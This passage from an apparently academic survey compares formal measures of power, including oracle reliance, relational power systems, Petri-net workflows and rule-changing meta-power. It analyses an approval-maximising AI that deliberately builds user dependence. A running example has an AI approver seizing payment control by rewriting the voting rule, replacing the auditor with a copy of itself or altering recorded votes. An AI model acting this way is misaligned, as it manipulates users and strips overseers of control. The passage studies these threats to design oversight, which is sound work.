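where δ is the rate at which reliance fades and η(mₜ) is the extent to which message mₜ builds it up. In the payment example, suppose the auditor copies the AI system's vote with probability ε and otherwise makes up her own mind, while everyone's votes are equally likely to be yes or no. The system's M is then 1/2 + ε/2, and the M of the auditor's own judgement is (1 − ε)/2. As ε rises from 0 to 1, the system gains full control and the auditor's judgement stops mattering. The Banzhaf values stay at 1/2 throughout, because the voting rule hasn't changed.

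Oberman sets four conditions on a measure of power for this setting:

- It must not depend on a probability distribution over goals.
- It must measure the ability to change outcomes, as opposed to how good the available outcomes happen to be.
- It must be zero when the oracle's messages have no effect, and must match the power of an agent acting directly when the person always complies.
- It must allow a subtraction that gives the person's loss as a single number.

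On Oberman's analysis, POWER fails the first two conditions and empowerment fails the last. A fall in empowerment from 1 bit to 0.19 bits doesn't show how much a person has lost of what she values.

Oberman meets the conditions with two separate definitions, one for the person and one for the oracle. The person's power is what she can guarantee. For each utility function u, which represents one possible set of goals, it is

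W_u(x, ε) = max over π of min over σ of V_u(x, ε; π, σ).

This is the value she can secure from state x with her best plan π if the oracle sends the worst possible messages σ. Her power is the collection of these values, one for each u. It resembles the guarantees of the action-based account, but it comes in degrees. The oracle's power is the largest change its messages can make in how often each state and action occurs, compared with the person's default behavior. The definitions differ because the person needs to know what she can still secure, while an assessor of the oracle needs to know how far it could shift events from their default course, including by destroying things.

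The central result assumes that the oracle can recommend anything the person could do unaided. If so, increasing ε never raises the value she can guarantee, whatever her goals are. An oracle with more influence can imitate one with less by using the extra influence to recommend what the person already intended, so it has every harmful option the weaker one has and may have others. The result holds for each utility function separately, so it doesn't require choosing a distribution of goals.

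An oracle's incentives determine whether it would build up reliance. Oberman considers an oracle that maximises the user's approval. A message that encourages dependence gets slightly less approval now, but people who rely on the oracle rate its later answers more highly. An oracle that gives enough weight to future approval will accept the lower approval now. In Oberman's numerical example, where each such message closes 1% of the remaining gap to full reliance, the oracle would send 64 of them, bringing ε to about 0.47, and then give the most helpful answers from that point on.

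Resetting the relationship at regular intervals can remove this incentive. With the same numbers, the best strategy includes no messages that encourage dependence when sessions last fifteen rounds. When sessions last sixteen rounds, it includes only one, which raises ε to just 0.01.

Oberman also finds that a single check at deployment gives no lasting protection. If the rule is that no message may shift behaviour by more than the current ε, every message passes automatically, even as ε rises. A fixed cap on ε limits how much of the person's guarantee can be lost, but neither a cap nor a reset undoes harm from advice the person has already followed.

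These results come from a model that Oberman calls a deliberate caricature, and they don't measure how quickly real people come to rely on AI systems. The person in the model either obeys the advice or ignores its content. The model doesn't cover a driver who takes a recommended turn as a sign of traffic ahead and then works out her own way around it. It also leaves out changes in what people want and the decay of their unaided skills.

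The person's power also falls even when the oracle gives excellent advice, because the definition is based on the worst advice it could give. Oberman defends this by citing Philip Pettit's view that people subject to someone else's arbitrary will are unfree, even if that will is never exercised. A separate index of the person's loss counts advice that actually helps in the oracle's favor.

### Undirected influence and unprompted obedience

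An agent can have a high influence score without being able to bring about the outcome it wants. Suppose an AI system has two unlabelled buttons, one that releases a payment and one that refuses it, and doesn't know which is which. Its empowerment is 1 bit, because the button it presses determines the outcome. Yet it can't deliberately release a payment, for the same reason that the agent in front of two doors can't deliberately choose the treasure. The score is still informative about what the system could do by accident, but it is a poor measure of what the system could do on purpose, at least until it learns which button does what.

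The opposite error arises when others obey an agent unprompted, as when the junior staff hold back invoices they expect the director to dislike. Nothing she does today would bring those invoices forward, so her empowerment over them is zero. Basteck and Lojkine's approach fits this case better because it varies preferences. If a modeller treats the staff's guesses as part of the procedure, the invoices appear in the director's menu.

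An AI system could end up in a similar position. After a year of following its advice, staff may know what it would recommend and act on that without asking. Its messages then change nothing, so Oberman's third condition requires its power to be zero, even though its earlier advice still shapes their work. Measuring from the start of the year would reveal the influence, but only if the assessor knew to look that far back. In Oberman's model, ε represents deference to the messages a system sends, which leaves out deference to a system that has stopped sending them.

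## Can power be defined by relations among agents?

An influence score shows how much depends on an agent, but not for whose sake the others act. Relational definitions start with the links between agents and treat each agent's power as its place among those links. Two works call this a "power system", in different senses. *Power Relations in Game Theory* (De Luca, 2023), the more mathematical of the two, defines A as having power over B if A can get B to do something for A's sake that B would not otherwise do. The requirement that the change serve A goes beyond Dahl's definition, which required only that B's conduct change.

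A power system is a pair Γ = (V, π), where V is a set of agents and π assigns each ordered pair of agents (i, j) a weight fᵢⱼ, the strength of i's direct power over j. The weights of direct power over any one agent add up to less than 1, so no agent is wholly under the control of others.

Each agent has an inertial utility u, which represents what it would want if nobody influenced it, and a compound utility U, which guides its choices. In the simpler of De Luca's two versions, the compound utility is a weighted average of everyone's inertial utilities:

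Uⱼ = Σ cᵢⱼ uᵢ, summed over all agents i.

The number cᵢⱼ is i's share in j's utility, which De Luca calls colonisation. Two rules derive the shares from the links:

- The shares in any one agent's utility add up to 1.
- If i and j are different agents, cᵢⱼ = Σ fₖⱼ cᵢₖ, summed over all agents k.

Under the second rule, an agent takes on part of the compound utility of whoever has power over it, including whatever that agent has taken on from others. Suppose that, in the payment example, the director has a link of weight 1/2 to the AI system, and the AI system has a link of weight 1/2 to the auditor. The shares are then as follows:

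| | Director's share | AI system's share | Auditor's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the director's utility | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| In the AI system's utility | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| In the auditor's utility | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Total power | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

Suppose the inertial utility of releasing a payment is 4 for the director and −1 for each of the others. The AI system's compound value for release is ½ × 4 − ½ × 1 = 1.5, and the auditor's is ¼ × 4 − ¼ × 1 − ½ × 1 = 0.25, so all three vote yes. Without the director's link to the AI system, the other two would both vote no and the company would refuse the payment. The voting rule gives every approver a Banzhaf value of 1/2 with or without that link.

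De Luca also defines three indices for the whole system, which always add up to 1. For any two agents, hierarchy is the difference between their shares in each other's utilities, and mutualism is twice the smaller share. Adding up each of these over all pairs and dividing by n − 1 gives the system's hierarchy and mutualism. The third index, freedom, measures how far agents follow their own inertial utilities. The example above has a hierarchy of 1/2, a freedom of 1/2 and no mutualism.

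Unlike the general scheme of a power system, De Luca's version has no separate components and no rule for changing the links. De Luca deliberately takes the weights as given, without asking where they come from.

### Power in a prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, A and B each choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In the following version, A's payoff comes first in each cell:

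| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both are selfish, both defect and get 1. *Mapping Power Relations* (2025) credits Grossi and Turrini's work of 2012 with first asking what would happen if a player acted on another's utility. Let B do so in part, giving weight w to A's payoff and 1 − w to its own. B then values the four outcomes like this:

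| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3 | 5(1 − w) |
| A defects | 5w | 1 |

A selfish A always defects. B then loses only 1 by cooperating, while A gains 4, so B cooperates when w is above 1/5, leaving A with 5 and B with 0. If A cooperated, B would lose 2 by cooperating and A would gain only 3, so B would cooperate only when w is above 2/5. Between 1/5 and 2/5, B would therefore exploit a cooperative A but give in to a selfish one. Above 2/5, B cooperates whatever A does.

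The weighting agrees with De Luca's definition when power runs only one way, since a single link of weight w gives A a share of w and leaves B with 1 − w. It differs when power runs both ways. With a link of weight f in each direction, each agent's share in the other's utility is f/(1 + f), because each takes on a utility that already contains part of its own. Links of 1/2, for example, give shares of 1/3. In this game, each player does best by cooperating, whatever the other does, only if both shares exceed 2/5, which requires links stronger than 2/3. De Luca uses a version with prison terms of up to six years, where shares above 1/6 are enough, so links of 1/2 produce mutual cooperation.

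De Luca (2024), in *A mathematical theory of power*, also allows negative weights, so that B can act against A. When both players are hostile, both defect. The later paper acknowledges that the method needs payoffs comparable between people. Doubling all of A's payoffs wouldn't change what a selfish A does, but it would lower the weight at which B gives in from 1/5 to 1/9. The earlier paper treats the comparison as subjective, so that what counts is how much A's gain matters to B. That is enough to describe B's choices, but it makes it hard to say whether A has more power over B than over someone else.

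### Promises and threats

When an agent acts for another's sake, power can seem to run in the wrong direction. In De Luca's "Lutheran Game", God chooses whether to save or damn a man, without any loss to himself, and the man can do nothing. God clearly holds all the power, but any influence he has over the man's preferences has no effect, because the man has no choice to make. The only influence that affects the outcome runs from the man to God, because God saves the man if God gives positive weight to the man's welfare.

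De Luca therefore separates actual power, the change in what B does, from potential power, the ability to make promises or threats. A's potential power over B is the extent to which B's welfare would vary with A's attitude towards B. Let W(f) be B's average payoff over all the game's equilibria when A gives weight f to B's utility and there are no other links. Then

P = ∫ |W(f) − W(0)| df, from f = −1 to f = 1.

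Dividing P by the difference between B's best and worst payoffs allows comparisons between games. In the Lutheran Game, the man's payoff is 100 for any positive f, −100 for any negative f, and 0 on average when God is indifferent. So P is 200, and dividing it by that difference, also 200, gives 1.

In the prisoner's dilemma above, a selfish B defects. If A gives B's payoff a weight above 1/5, A cooperates and B gets 5. At any lower weight, A defects and B gets 1. P is therefore 4 × 4/5 = 3.2, or 0.64 after dividing by the range of 5. The game is symmetric, so B has the same potential power over A, even when only one of them has actual power over the other.

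All of A's potential power here is power to reward, because a selfish A already does the worst it can to B. Li and Dennis measure only the ability to harm, so they would assign A no power over B in this case.

A can turn potential power into actual power by offering to favour B if B favours A, and threatening to harm B otherwise. This requires B to have something to give, which is why God gains nothing from threatening the man. De Luca draws the odd conclusion that domination and submission are the same behaviour, since in both cases an agent favours or harms another in order to be favoured in return. The theory doesn't predict when a threat will work, and De Luca concedes that someone who has been punished may or may not obey next time. Two agents with the same potential power may therefore end up with very different amounts of actual power.

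### Power over power

An agent can also use a link to strengthen or weaken others. *The Foundations of Political Realism* (Poulshock, 2019) defines power as "a quantity reflecting an agent's ability to affect the power of other agents". The definition is deliberately recursive, since it uses the word it defines. Poulshock wanted to give a mathematical form to political realism, the view that states pursue power because no higher authority protects them.

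His model avoids circularity by dating the quantities. Each agent has a size, which is the amount of power it holds now, and a tactic, which divides that amount between keeping it, helping others and harming others. Today's sizes and tactics determine tomorrow's sizes, so no quantity depends on itself. An agent's next size is

λ × (what it keeps) + β × (what others spend on helping it) − μ × (what others spend on harming it).

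Here λ is at most 1, because unused power tends to decay. β is greater than 1, so help gives the receiver more than the giver loses, and μ is greater than β, because destroying is easier than building. A size can't fall below 0.

Poulshock uses λ = 1, β = 2 and μ = 3, and has agents keep nine-tenths of their power. Suppose X, Y and Z each start with 100. X and Y help each other, and Z attacks Y:

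| Agent | Keeps | Gains from help | Loses to attack | Next size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90 | 2 × 10 = 20 | 0 | 110 |
| Y | 90 | 2 × 10 = 20 | 3 × 10 = 30 | 80 |
| Z | 90 | 0 | 0 | 90 |

If nobody changes tactics, the sizes after another round are 115, 67 and 81. X's help now adds 22 to Y because X has grown, while Z's attack takes only 27 from Y because Z has shrunk.

Z had a reason to attack, even though attacking used up some of its own power. Poulshock assumes that agents want to be powerful both in absolute terms and relative to others, and gives an agent of size s a utility of s^α divided by the sum of all agents' squared sizes. With his value of α = 2.25, Z's utility after the first round is about 0.94. If Z had kept all its power, its size would have stayed at 100, but X and Y would both have grown to 110, and Z's utility would have been about 0.92.

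The recursion is mathematically harmless, but it needs starting sizes, and the definition gives no way to measure them. Multiplying every starting size by ten multiplies every later size by ten, so the numbers have meaning only relative to one another. Power in the model also affects nothing except power. Poulshock acknowledges this and suggests adding resources for agents to fight over.

He reports that the model reproduces familiar patterns such as divide and rule. But he chose the parameter values because they seemed to produce the desired behaviour, so the match is weak evidence for the model. He also does not specify how agents choose their tactics. *Power Allocation Games on Signed Networks* (2025) explains this choice for a related game, in which countries divide their power among themselves, their friends and their enemies. It proves that the game has an equilibrium in which no country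 is in danger, enemies commit equal amounts of power against each other, and friends send each other none.

Poulshock's definition covers less than second-order power, though the two may sound alike. An agent in his model can strengthen or weaken Y, but it can't directly interfere with the relationship between X and Y. If the director took away the auditor's vote, the model could show only that the auditor had become weaker, not which of her powers she had lost.

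### Chains of command and the direction of benefit

A map of relations can show which links an agent's power depends on. *Power and Leadership* (Bar-Yam, 2018), the other work to use the name "power system", defines power as the transfer of decisions about one person's actions to another. Bar-Yam adopts the sociologist Michael Mann's four types of power and explains each by why people yield to it. They yield to political power because they expect the group to benefit from central decisions, to military power from fear of harm, to economic power for reward, and to ideological power because they have accepted someone else's values.

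He describes a society by listing, for each group, who holds each type of power over it. One of his examples is a dictatorship with one leader, an army of 1,000 and a public of one million:

| Group | Political | Military | Economic | Ideological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | Leader | Army | Public | Leader |
| Army | Leader | Army | Leader | Leader |
| Public | Leader | Army | Leader | Leader |

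The table shows that the leader's power depends on a loop: he pays the army, the army coerces the public, and the public pays him taxes. Someone who wanted to remove him could cut off the army's wages. A ranking would put him first without showing this loop. Bar-Yam leaves how people come to hold these roles to a later article.

Maps also show who benefits from a link, which isn't always the more powerful party alone. In one of De Luca's examples, four peasants decide how many hours to work for a landowner, who wants as many hours as possible but makes no choices. The hourly wage is 20 minus the total hours on offer, and no peasant will work for less than 1. The peasants' earnings above that minimum, worked out from De Luca's formulas, depend on who gives weight to whose interests:

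| Links | Earnings of each linked peasant | Earnings of each other peasant |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 14.4 |
| Landowner has a link of 0.8 to one peasant | 21 | 9 |
| Landowner has links of 0.8 to all four | 2.8 | – |
| Two peasants form a union, with links of 0.8 each way | 11.9 | 21.4 |

The first peasant to submit gains at the expense of the other three. If all four submit, each is much worse off than if none had. The small union raises the wage, but the benefit goes to the peasants who stayed out. A score for the landowner's influence would rise with each submission without showing these effects on the peasants.

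The most important influence on a relationship sometimes comes from outside it. *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* (2026) describes the relation between a person and an AI companion as having three positions but only two agents, the user and the company behind the companion. The company acts from outside the conversation. In a friendship between two people, by contrast, no outsider has discretion over how they treat each other. Measuring only the influence between the user and the companion would miss the company.

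### When influence doesn't pass along the chain

De Luca's shares assume that influence is transitive, which means that if A influences B and B influences C, then A influences C. De Luca admits this is open to doubt. In the payment example, the AI system might follow the director's wishes about office supplies, while the auditor relies on the system only for detecting fraud. The director would then have no influence on the auditor, although the calculation gives the director a quarter of the auditor's utility. If that share went back to the AI system's own inertial utility, the auditor would vote no on the payment.

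De Luca suggests drawing separate maps for different kinds of relation and letting influence pass only along links on the same map. Bar-Yam's four types are one way to do this, but they wouldn't separate office supplies from fraud. The finer the division, the less the chain calculation adds to a list of direct links. A modeller also has to decide which map each link belongs on before calculating anything.

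Multiplying the weights also shrinks the share at every step. After five links of 0.9, the agent at the top has a share of 0.59 in the utility of the agent at the bottom. This suits advice or loyalty, which may weaken as they pass from person to person, better than orders, which a disciplined organisation passes down unchanged. Culp argues that power has to be modelled as a relation, but attaching a single number to that relation may still not show what passes between the agents, such as advice or orders.

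### Can anyone observe the weights?

The weights are also difficult to measure. If B cooperates with a defecting A in the prisoner's dilemma, an observer learns only that w is at least 1/5. Even that requires knowing what B would have wanted without A's influence, but B's choices reveal only its compound utility. This account therefore shares the counterfactual account's problem of choosing a baseline, in this case a baseline for preferences. The problem is especially hard for an AI system trained from the start to serve its developer's aims, since it may have no earlier preferences to treat as its inertial utility.

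De Luca calls the definition behaviourist and says that B's reasons for favouring A don't matter. B may be generous, afraid of punishment or following its conscience. A devoted friend and a frightened subordinate can thus have the same weight, but only the subordinate would act differently if A lost the means to punish. Predicting that change requires knowing B's reason as well as the weight.

A map of AI agents inside an organisation can avoid these weights by using access rights. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) draws a link from agent U to agent V when U can write to a resource that V can read, and a two-way link when policy allows two agents to communicate directly. If the AI approver can write notes on an invoice and another software agent reads the invoice before preparing the auditor's summary, the map shows a route from the approver to the summary. An inspector can find this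 link in the permissions without knowing either agent's preferences.

Such a link shows only that influence is possible. A note that nobody uses produces the same link as one that settles every decision. This may be acceptable for security, because an inspector wants to find every route an agent might use, including ones it hasn't used yet. But estimating how much the auditor's vote depends on the AI system also requires evidence about behaviour.

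Any map of relations among agents can also go out of date because of the decisions it describes. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) models people, AI agents, resources, decisions and limits on delegation, and includes a graph of which decisions depend on which. Each decision can change what agents can later observe, what they may do and who receives the next decision. For example, if the AI system uses an ordinary vote to approve a request that routes future invoices through its own summaries, it adds a link to the map.

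## Can powers belong to roles and parts of a system?

Relational definitions attach power to particular agents, but organisations usually attach it to positions. If the auditor resigns, her vote passes to whoever the company appoints next. The new auditor may not influence anyone yet, but from her first day she can help release a payment, because the company's rules give that power to the role.

### Powers that rules confer

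The standard legal vocabulary for such powers comes from the American jurist Hohfeld (*Hohfeld on Rights*). He thought formal definitions of the basic legal relations were always unsatisfactory, so he explained the relations through pairs of opposites and correlatives. A power is control over a legal relation. Its correlative is a liability, which here means that someone else can change your legal position, not that you owe damages. The opposite of a power is a disability, and the opposite of a liability is an immunity. For example, a landowner has a liability towards a sheriff whom a court has empowered to sell her land, but an immunity against her neighbours, who can't sell it.

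These distinctions matter even when nobody uses the power. Suppose one company lets the director replace the auditor at will, while another reserves that decision for the board. The auditor's vote has a Banzhaf value of 1/2 in both companies, but she has a liability towards the director in the first and an immunity in the second.

A rule confers a power by making one act count as another. The philosopher John Searle expressed such rules in the form "A counts as B in context C". In the payment example, an approver's click on a button counts as a yes vote if the payment is pending, and two yes votes count as the company's authorisation. A visitor who clicks the same button at the auditor's desk sends the same signal but hasn't voted. The power therefore belongs to the role of approver, and the context determines who fills that role. Roversi denies that such rules must have the counts-as form,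 but agrees that rules can make new activities possible.

### How a Petri net describes a process

To compare what the rules confer with what agents can physically do, we need a model of the process. A Petri net is a diagram of a process, made up of transitions and places that hold tokens. Tokens stand for resources or conditions. A transition is an event that takes tokens from its input places and adds tokens to its output places. It can fire, or occur, only if its input places hold enough tokens. A marking is the number of tokens in each place at a given moment, and it shows how far the process has got.

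In a net for the payment vote, each approver starts with one token, an unused ballot, and one more token stands for the pending payment:

| Transition | Takes | Adds |
|---|---|---|
| Director votes yes | Director's ballot | 1 yes vote |
| Auditor votes yes | Auditor's ballot | 1 yes vote |
| AI system votes yes | AI system's ballot | 1 yes vote |
| Send the payment | 2 yes votes and the pending payment | 1 sent payment |

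A no vote would use up a ballot without adding a yes vote. The threshold of two is a number on a single arrow, so it can be changed without altering anything else. The agents who can fire each transition are listed separately, so when a new auditor arrives, only her entry changes.

### When authority and ability come apart

Marino and colleagues use a Petri net to model their broker, who can have the power to sell an owner's goods without the ability, or the reverse. The tokens show whether the goods are still there, whether the owner has told the broker to sell them, and whether the broker's mandate is active. The broker can sell only if all three tokens are present. Alongside the net, the model keeps a list of the powers and duties that each person currently has. Every event moves tokens and may update this list, but the list never prevents an event. The order of events then determines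 whether the broker ends up in one of these two situations or in a third:

| Events | Can the broker sell? | Broker's position under the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction, sale | No, the goods are gone | Still has the power to sell |
| Instruction, bankruptcy | Yes | Has lost the power to sell |
| Instruction, bankruptcy, seizure of the goods by a creditor | No | Still has a duty to sell |

The third case is a duty that the broker can no longer fulfil. All three cases can arise even if nobody misbehaves. A designer could find them all before the process starts by checking every order in which the events might happen. The number of combinations to check is finite if the number of tokens has an upper limit and the list of possible powers and duties is finite.

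The two kinds of mismatch need different repairs. If a power outlasts the ability to use it, a new rule can end it, for example by making the sale cancel the power to sell. If an ability outlasts the power, the designer has to change the process, for example by having bankruptcy remove the token for the mandate, because Marino and colleagues prove that editing the rules never changes what anyone in the model can do. A company that withdraws an AI system's authority to release payments but leaves its login active has changed only the rules, and the system can still release payments. The company could also remove the mismatch by authorising whatever the system can already do. Marino and colleagues exclude such repairs unless there is a separate reason for them, since they may only authorise a design fault.

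The model doesn't determine whether an act without authority still has its intended legal effect, which is an important question about institutional power. For example, if the bankrupt broker sells the goods, the model classifies the sale as illegitimate but doesn't settle whether the buyer owns them.

### Measuring power in a workflow

The same group had already used Petri nets to measure how much power each agent has in a workflow. Marino, van Binsbergen and colleagues, in *Exploring Measures of Agentic Power for Organisational Workflow Structures*, start with the power involved in a single action, which they call atomic power. It has five aspects:

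- Sufficiency: the action is certain to produce the outcome.
- Usability: the agent can perform the action.
- Opportunity: the outcome has not happened yet.
- Counterfactuality: the outcome will not happen without the action.
- Strength: how much the action produces, if the outcome comes in amounts.

Sufficiency resembles the guarantees of the action-based account, and counterfactuality comes from the counterfactual account. An approver's yes satisfies both conditions only if the other two approvers have already cast one yes and one no, so atomic power is a demanding standard for people who decide jointly. Letting an action succeed with some probability can relax the definition.

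Two indices extend the idea from single actions to whole processes. The usability index measures an agent's share of the steps in a process. If three agents can perform a step, each gets a third of it. The published values average these shares over every point at which the process might stop, so early steps count for more. The gatekeeper index measures how many later steps depend on the steps an agent can perform. Step v is the gatekeeper of step w if every route to w passes through v and no other compulsory step comes between them.

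The other two measures treat the workflow as a cooperative game, in which agents form coalitions to reach a goal. A coalition wins if its members can perform every step of at least one route to the end. The Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf indices then apply as they do to voting. For four simple processes with three agents, the results are as follows, with the values in each cell for agents 1, 2 and 3:

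| Who can do what | Usability | Gatekeeper | Shapley–Shubik |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three steps, everyone can do all of them | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| Three steps, only agent 1 can do the last | 0.41, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Agent 1 can do all three steps, agent 2 the first two, agent 3 only the first | 0.45, 0.34, 0.20 | 0.42, 0.42, 0.17 | 1, 0, 0 |
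| Two parallel branches, one for agent 1 or 2 and one for agent 3; anyone can start or finish | 0.30, 0.30, 0.40 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.17, 0.17, 0.67 |

The gatekeeper index does not show the bottleneck in the second process because nothing comes after the last step. The Shapley–Shubik index shows it, but gives the second and third processes the same values, although agent 3 can do less in the third. A company that wants to know whose absence would stop its payments should therefore use a coalition index, while usability better shows how widely it has shared out the work.

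Marino and colleagues also modelled table football, where passes can fail and opponents can intercept the ball. In a team with four defenders, three midfielders and three attackers, an attacker has a Shapley–Shubik value of 0.135 and a midfielder 0.126 when there are no opponents. Against a team with three defenders, five midfielders and two attackers, the attacker's value falls to 0.075, below the midfielder's 0.080. The usability values don't change, because that index doesn't account for the chance of failure. However, the number of coalitions doubles with each additional agent, so 20 agents form more than a million. Marino and colleagues therefore consider the coalition indices unsuitable for large real processes.

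Coalition indices can also assign power to a part of the system that has no say in the outcome. Suppose a program sends the money as soon as it receives two yes votes. If we count the program as an agent, a coalition can complete a payment only if it contains the program and two of the three approvers. The program's Shapley–Shubik value is then 1/2 and each approver's is 1/6. The program can't refuse to pay, but it gets the same score as a clerk who could, because these indices assume that agents take every opportunity to act. The score shows how much the process depends on the program. Whether anyone has power through the program depends on who can stop or rewrite it, which none of the four indices measures.

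### Power over power

In *The Social Power Paradigm*, the sociologists Burns, Hall and McGinty (2016) use "meta-power", or "power over power", to mean the ability to change the terms on which others act. An actor may have great power within a game but none to change its rules. They argue that Dahl and others who define power as control over someone's behaviour have missed the part of power that has been more important historically. Burns reports that Lukes considered discussing meta-power in the 2005 edition of his book on power but decided against it.

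Meta-power can change what others are able to do, what they gain or lose by doing it, or what they believe and value. Second-order powers are a narrower class, because they create, remove or change powers. A bonus for quick approvals might change how the auditor votes without changing her powers. Burns and colleagues also distinguish meta-power that people exercise from a structural form, in which institutions such as those of capitalism shape people's opportunities without anyone directing them. A record of who can change what can't include the structural form, because each entry needs a holder. Burns and colleagues add that control over rules is never total, because rules depend on weaker agents to accept and apply them.

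Their account is verbal, but counts-as rules could formalise part of it. In *When Do Rule Changes Count-as Legal Rule Changes?*, King, Dignum and Jonker add rules under which an act counts as changing another rule. For example, a group's vote might count as changing the law if its members make up the government. The new law may redefine who belongs to the government, and so who can make the next change. In the payment example, an AI system that could decide who counts as an approver might replace the auditor with a copy of itself. The system would then control two of the three votes, which is enough to meet the unchanged two-vote requirement.

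A rule can also allow or block a change depending on the effects the change would have. King and colleagues discuss, for example, the ban on retroactive criminal laws in the European Convention on Human Rights. To apply the ban, one has to work out whether a proposed law would make people criminals for their past actions. A company could likewise let the AI system revise the approval rule unless the revision would let one approver release payments alone. Checking that condition means calculating what each approver could guarantee under the new rule, so a second-order rule may need one of the ordinary definitions of power.

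### When the AI system can rewrite the rule

Suppose instead that the company sets no such condition. Before each vote, the AI system may rewrite the rule so that its vote alone decides. If everyone votes yes or no with equal chance, the approvers' M values are:

| Approver | Two votes out of three decide | The AI system's vote decides |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | 1/2 | 1 |
| Director | 1/2 | 0 |
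| Auditor | 1/2 | 0 |

A one-step measure doesn't show this if it is taken before the system has rewritten anything. Each approver has an M of 1/2 under the rule in force at that point, the same as in a company where the AI system can't change the rule.

Measuring the effect of the rewrite itself doesn't help either, because the rewrite can change whose vote the payment depends on without changing how likely the payment is. If the system votes yes half the time whatever the rule, the chance of release is 1/2 with or without the rewrite, so the rewrite has an M of 0.

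### Is a power system only a larger game?

A game theorist might reply that the calculation left out half the game. If the state includes the rule in force, rewriting the rule is a move like any other, and the vote is the next move. The ordinary definitions then register the AI system's position, provided that they cover both moves:

| AI system's power over the payment | Vote alone | Rewrite, then vote |
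|---|---|---|
| Results it can guarantee | Neither | Release or refusal, as it chooses |
| POWER | 7/12 | 2/3 |
| Empowerment | 0.19 bits | 1 bit |

On this view, a power system is only a larger game whose state includes the rules. Existing formal work supports this, since King and colleagues treat the rules currently in force as facts within the state, and Marino and colleagues combine the tokens and the list of powers into a single configuration. Second-order powers therefore need no new mathematics. Under the action-based account, the director and the auditor lose power in the larger game even before anyone rewrites the rules. Together they could once refuse any payment, whatever the AI system did. They can no longer guarantee this, even if the system never uses its right to rewrite the rules.

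Measures based on probabilities work less well here because they need a forecast. If the system rewrites the rule with probability q, whatever the others intend, the director's M over the next payment is (1 − q)/2. If the AI system has never used its right, an assessor might set q at 0. The director's M would then be 1/2, as if the right did not exist. A record of powers includes the entry that lets the system change the rule, whatever the forecast. In Hohfeld's terms, the director has a liability in this company and would have an immunity in a company without that entry.

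It can also be hard to tell how far ahead is "far enough". Suppose the AI system can't rewrite the approval rule but can add itself to the list of people who are allowed to. It then needs three moves to control the payment, and a measure that covers only two will miss this. With a record, an inspector can work backwards from the payment, checking who decides it, who can change the approval rule, and who can change the list of people allowed to change that rule. An exhaustive search of the larger game would find the same chain, but it would also have to go through every combination of votes along the way.

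Even a correct result from the larger game doesn't show which part of the system to fix. Each of the following abilities would let the AI system choose between release and refusal:

| Component the AI system can change | How it gains control | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| The approval rule | It makes its own vote decisive | Letting only the board change the rule |
| The list of approvers | It replaces the auditor with a copy of itself | Letting only the board appoint approvers |
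| The program that records votes | It records the auditor's vote to match its own | Removing its access to the program |

After the change, M is 1 for the AI system in all three cases, and it can guarantee the same results in each. A full description of the game would distinguish the cases, because it has to include these moves. But a game whose states list the rules and whose moves specify who can change which component already contains a power system. The larger game can express everything in the record, as the objection says, but this is no reason to leave the record out.

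Like the broker's sale, a change to a rule can work in practice without being valid. In King and colleagues' account, an attempt to change a rule without authority fails and leaves the institution unchanged. But a payment program might follow the edited rule even if the editor had no authority. A transition rule that describes only the program's behaviour can be used to predict that the money will leave the account, but not to determine whether the company has validly authorised the payment.

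An act's validity can change after the act. In another of King and colleagues' examples, a monarch decrees that everyone must paint their fences white, and parliament then retroactively removes the monarch's power to make laws, which cancels the decree. Their model handles this by keeping successive versions of the institution's history. Similarly, if a company retroactively withdrew an AI system's authority to make payments, the system's past payments would become unauthorised, though the money would already have gone. A larger game could include all these versions, but its states would have to contain the institution's past as well as its present.

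A record shows that the AI system can change the approval rule, but an assessor still needs the ordinary measures to judge how likely the system is to do so and how much the payments matter. Like the larger game, the record also covers only the components and changes that someone has thought to list.

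## When does an AI system itself hold power?

Every entry in a record of powers needs a holder. The payment example has so far treated the AI system as an approver in its own right, but a developer trained it and the company operates it, so any of the three could be the real holder of its vote. The formulas can't settle this, because M is 1/2 for whichever of them determines the third vote.

### Tool or holder of power?

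In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) treats power as a relation in which one agent can shape another's life by affecting her prospects, her options, or her beliefs and desires. He leaves aside whether social structures can themselves hold power over people. That question is separate from Abizadeh's view that agents get power from their place in a structure.

Many automated systems are only tools. For example, Meta put a four-foot boundary around each avatar in its virtual world Horizons so that users can't invade one another's personal space. Software enforces the boundary, but Meta has the power because it chose the boundary. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that even AI that behaves exactly as its operators intend can alter power relations among people.

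Lazar thinks a computing system may hold power itself if its behaviour comes from its own learning, and if it works too fast and on too large a scale for its designers and operators to control. Roughly, A very likely has power over B if:

- A can substantially affect B;
- A is able to do otherwise;
- A is not under the effective control of some other agent.

He considers chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude fairly clear cases. A system can meet these conditions without being conscious or a moral agent.

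Whether a company has effective control of an AI system can depend on how many decisions the system makes. Suppose the system votes on 1,000 payments a day and staff have time to check 50. They can reverse any particular vote, but at least 950 a day will stand unchecked, so the company controls individual votes but not the votes as a whole. The company also can't establish control by listing the system's permissions, because a system may be able to do more than it is permitted to do, as when AI agents reached outside systems without authorisation in 2026.

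Lazar also says that if designers or operators have effective control, they, not the system, have the power. This seems too strict, because a manager whose boss can overrule her still has power over her staff. A record of powers can have separate entries for the system's power over payments and the company's power over the system.

### Whose purposes does the system serve?

In *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, Shea (2026) argues that AI agents differ fundamentally from living things. Both have purposes, unlike rocks and glaciers, but people currently impose an AI agent's purposes from outside, while living things have their own. Shea doesn't think only biological systems could ever have purposes of their own, and sees tiny hints that AI systems could develop in that direction.

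On a stronger version of this view, an AI agent's sub-goals would have no meaning apart from the goals people set. If the AI approver tried to win the auditor's trust, for example, it would do so only because the company told it to get suppliers paid promptly.

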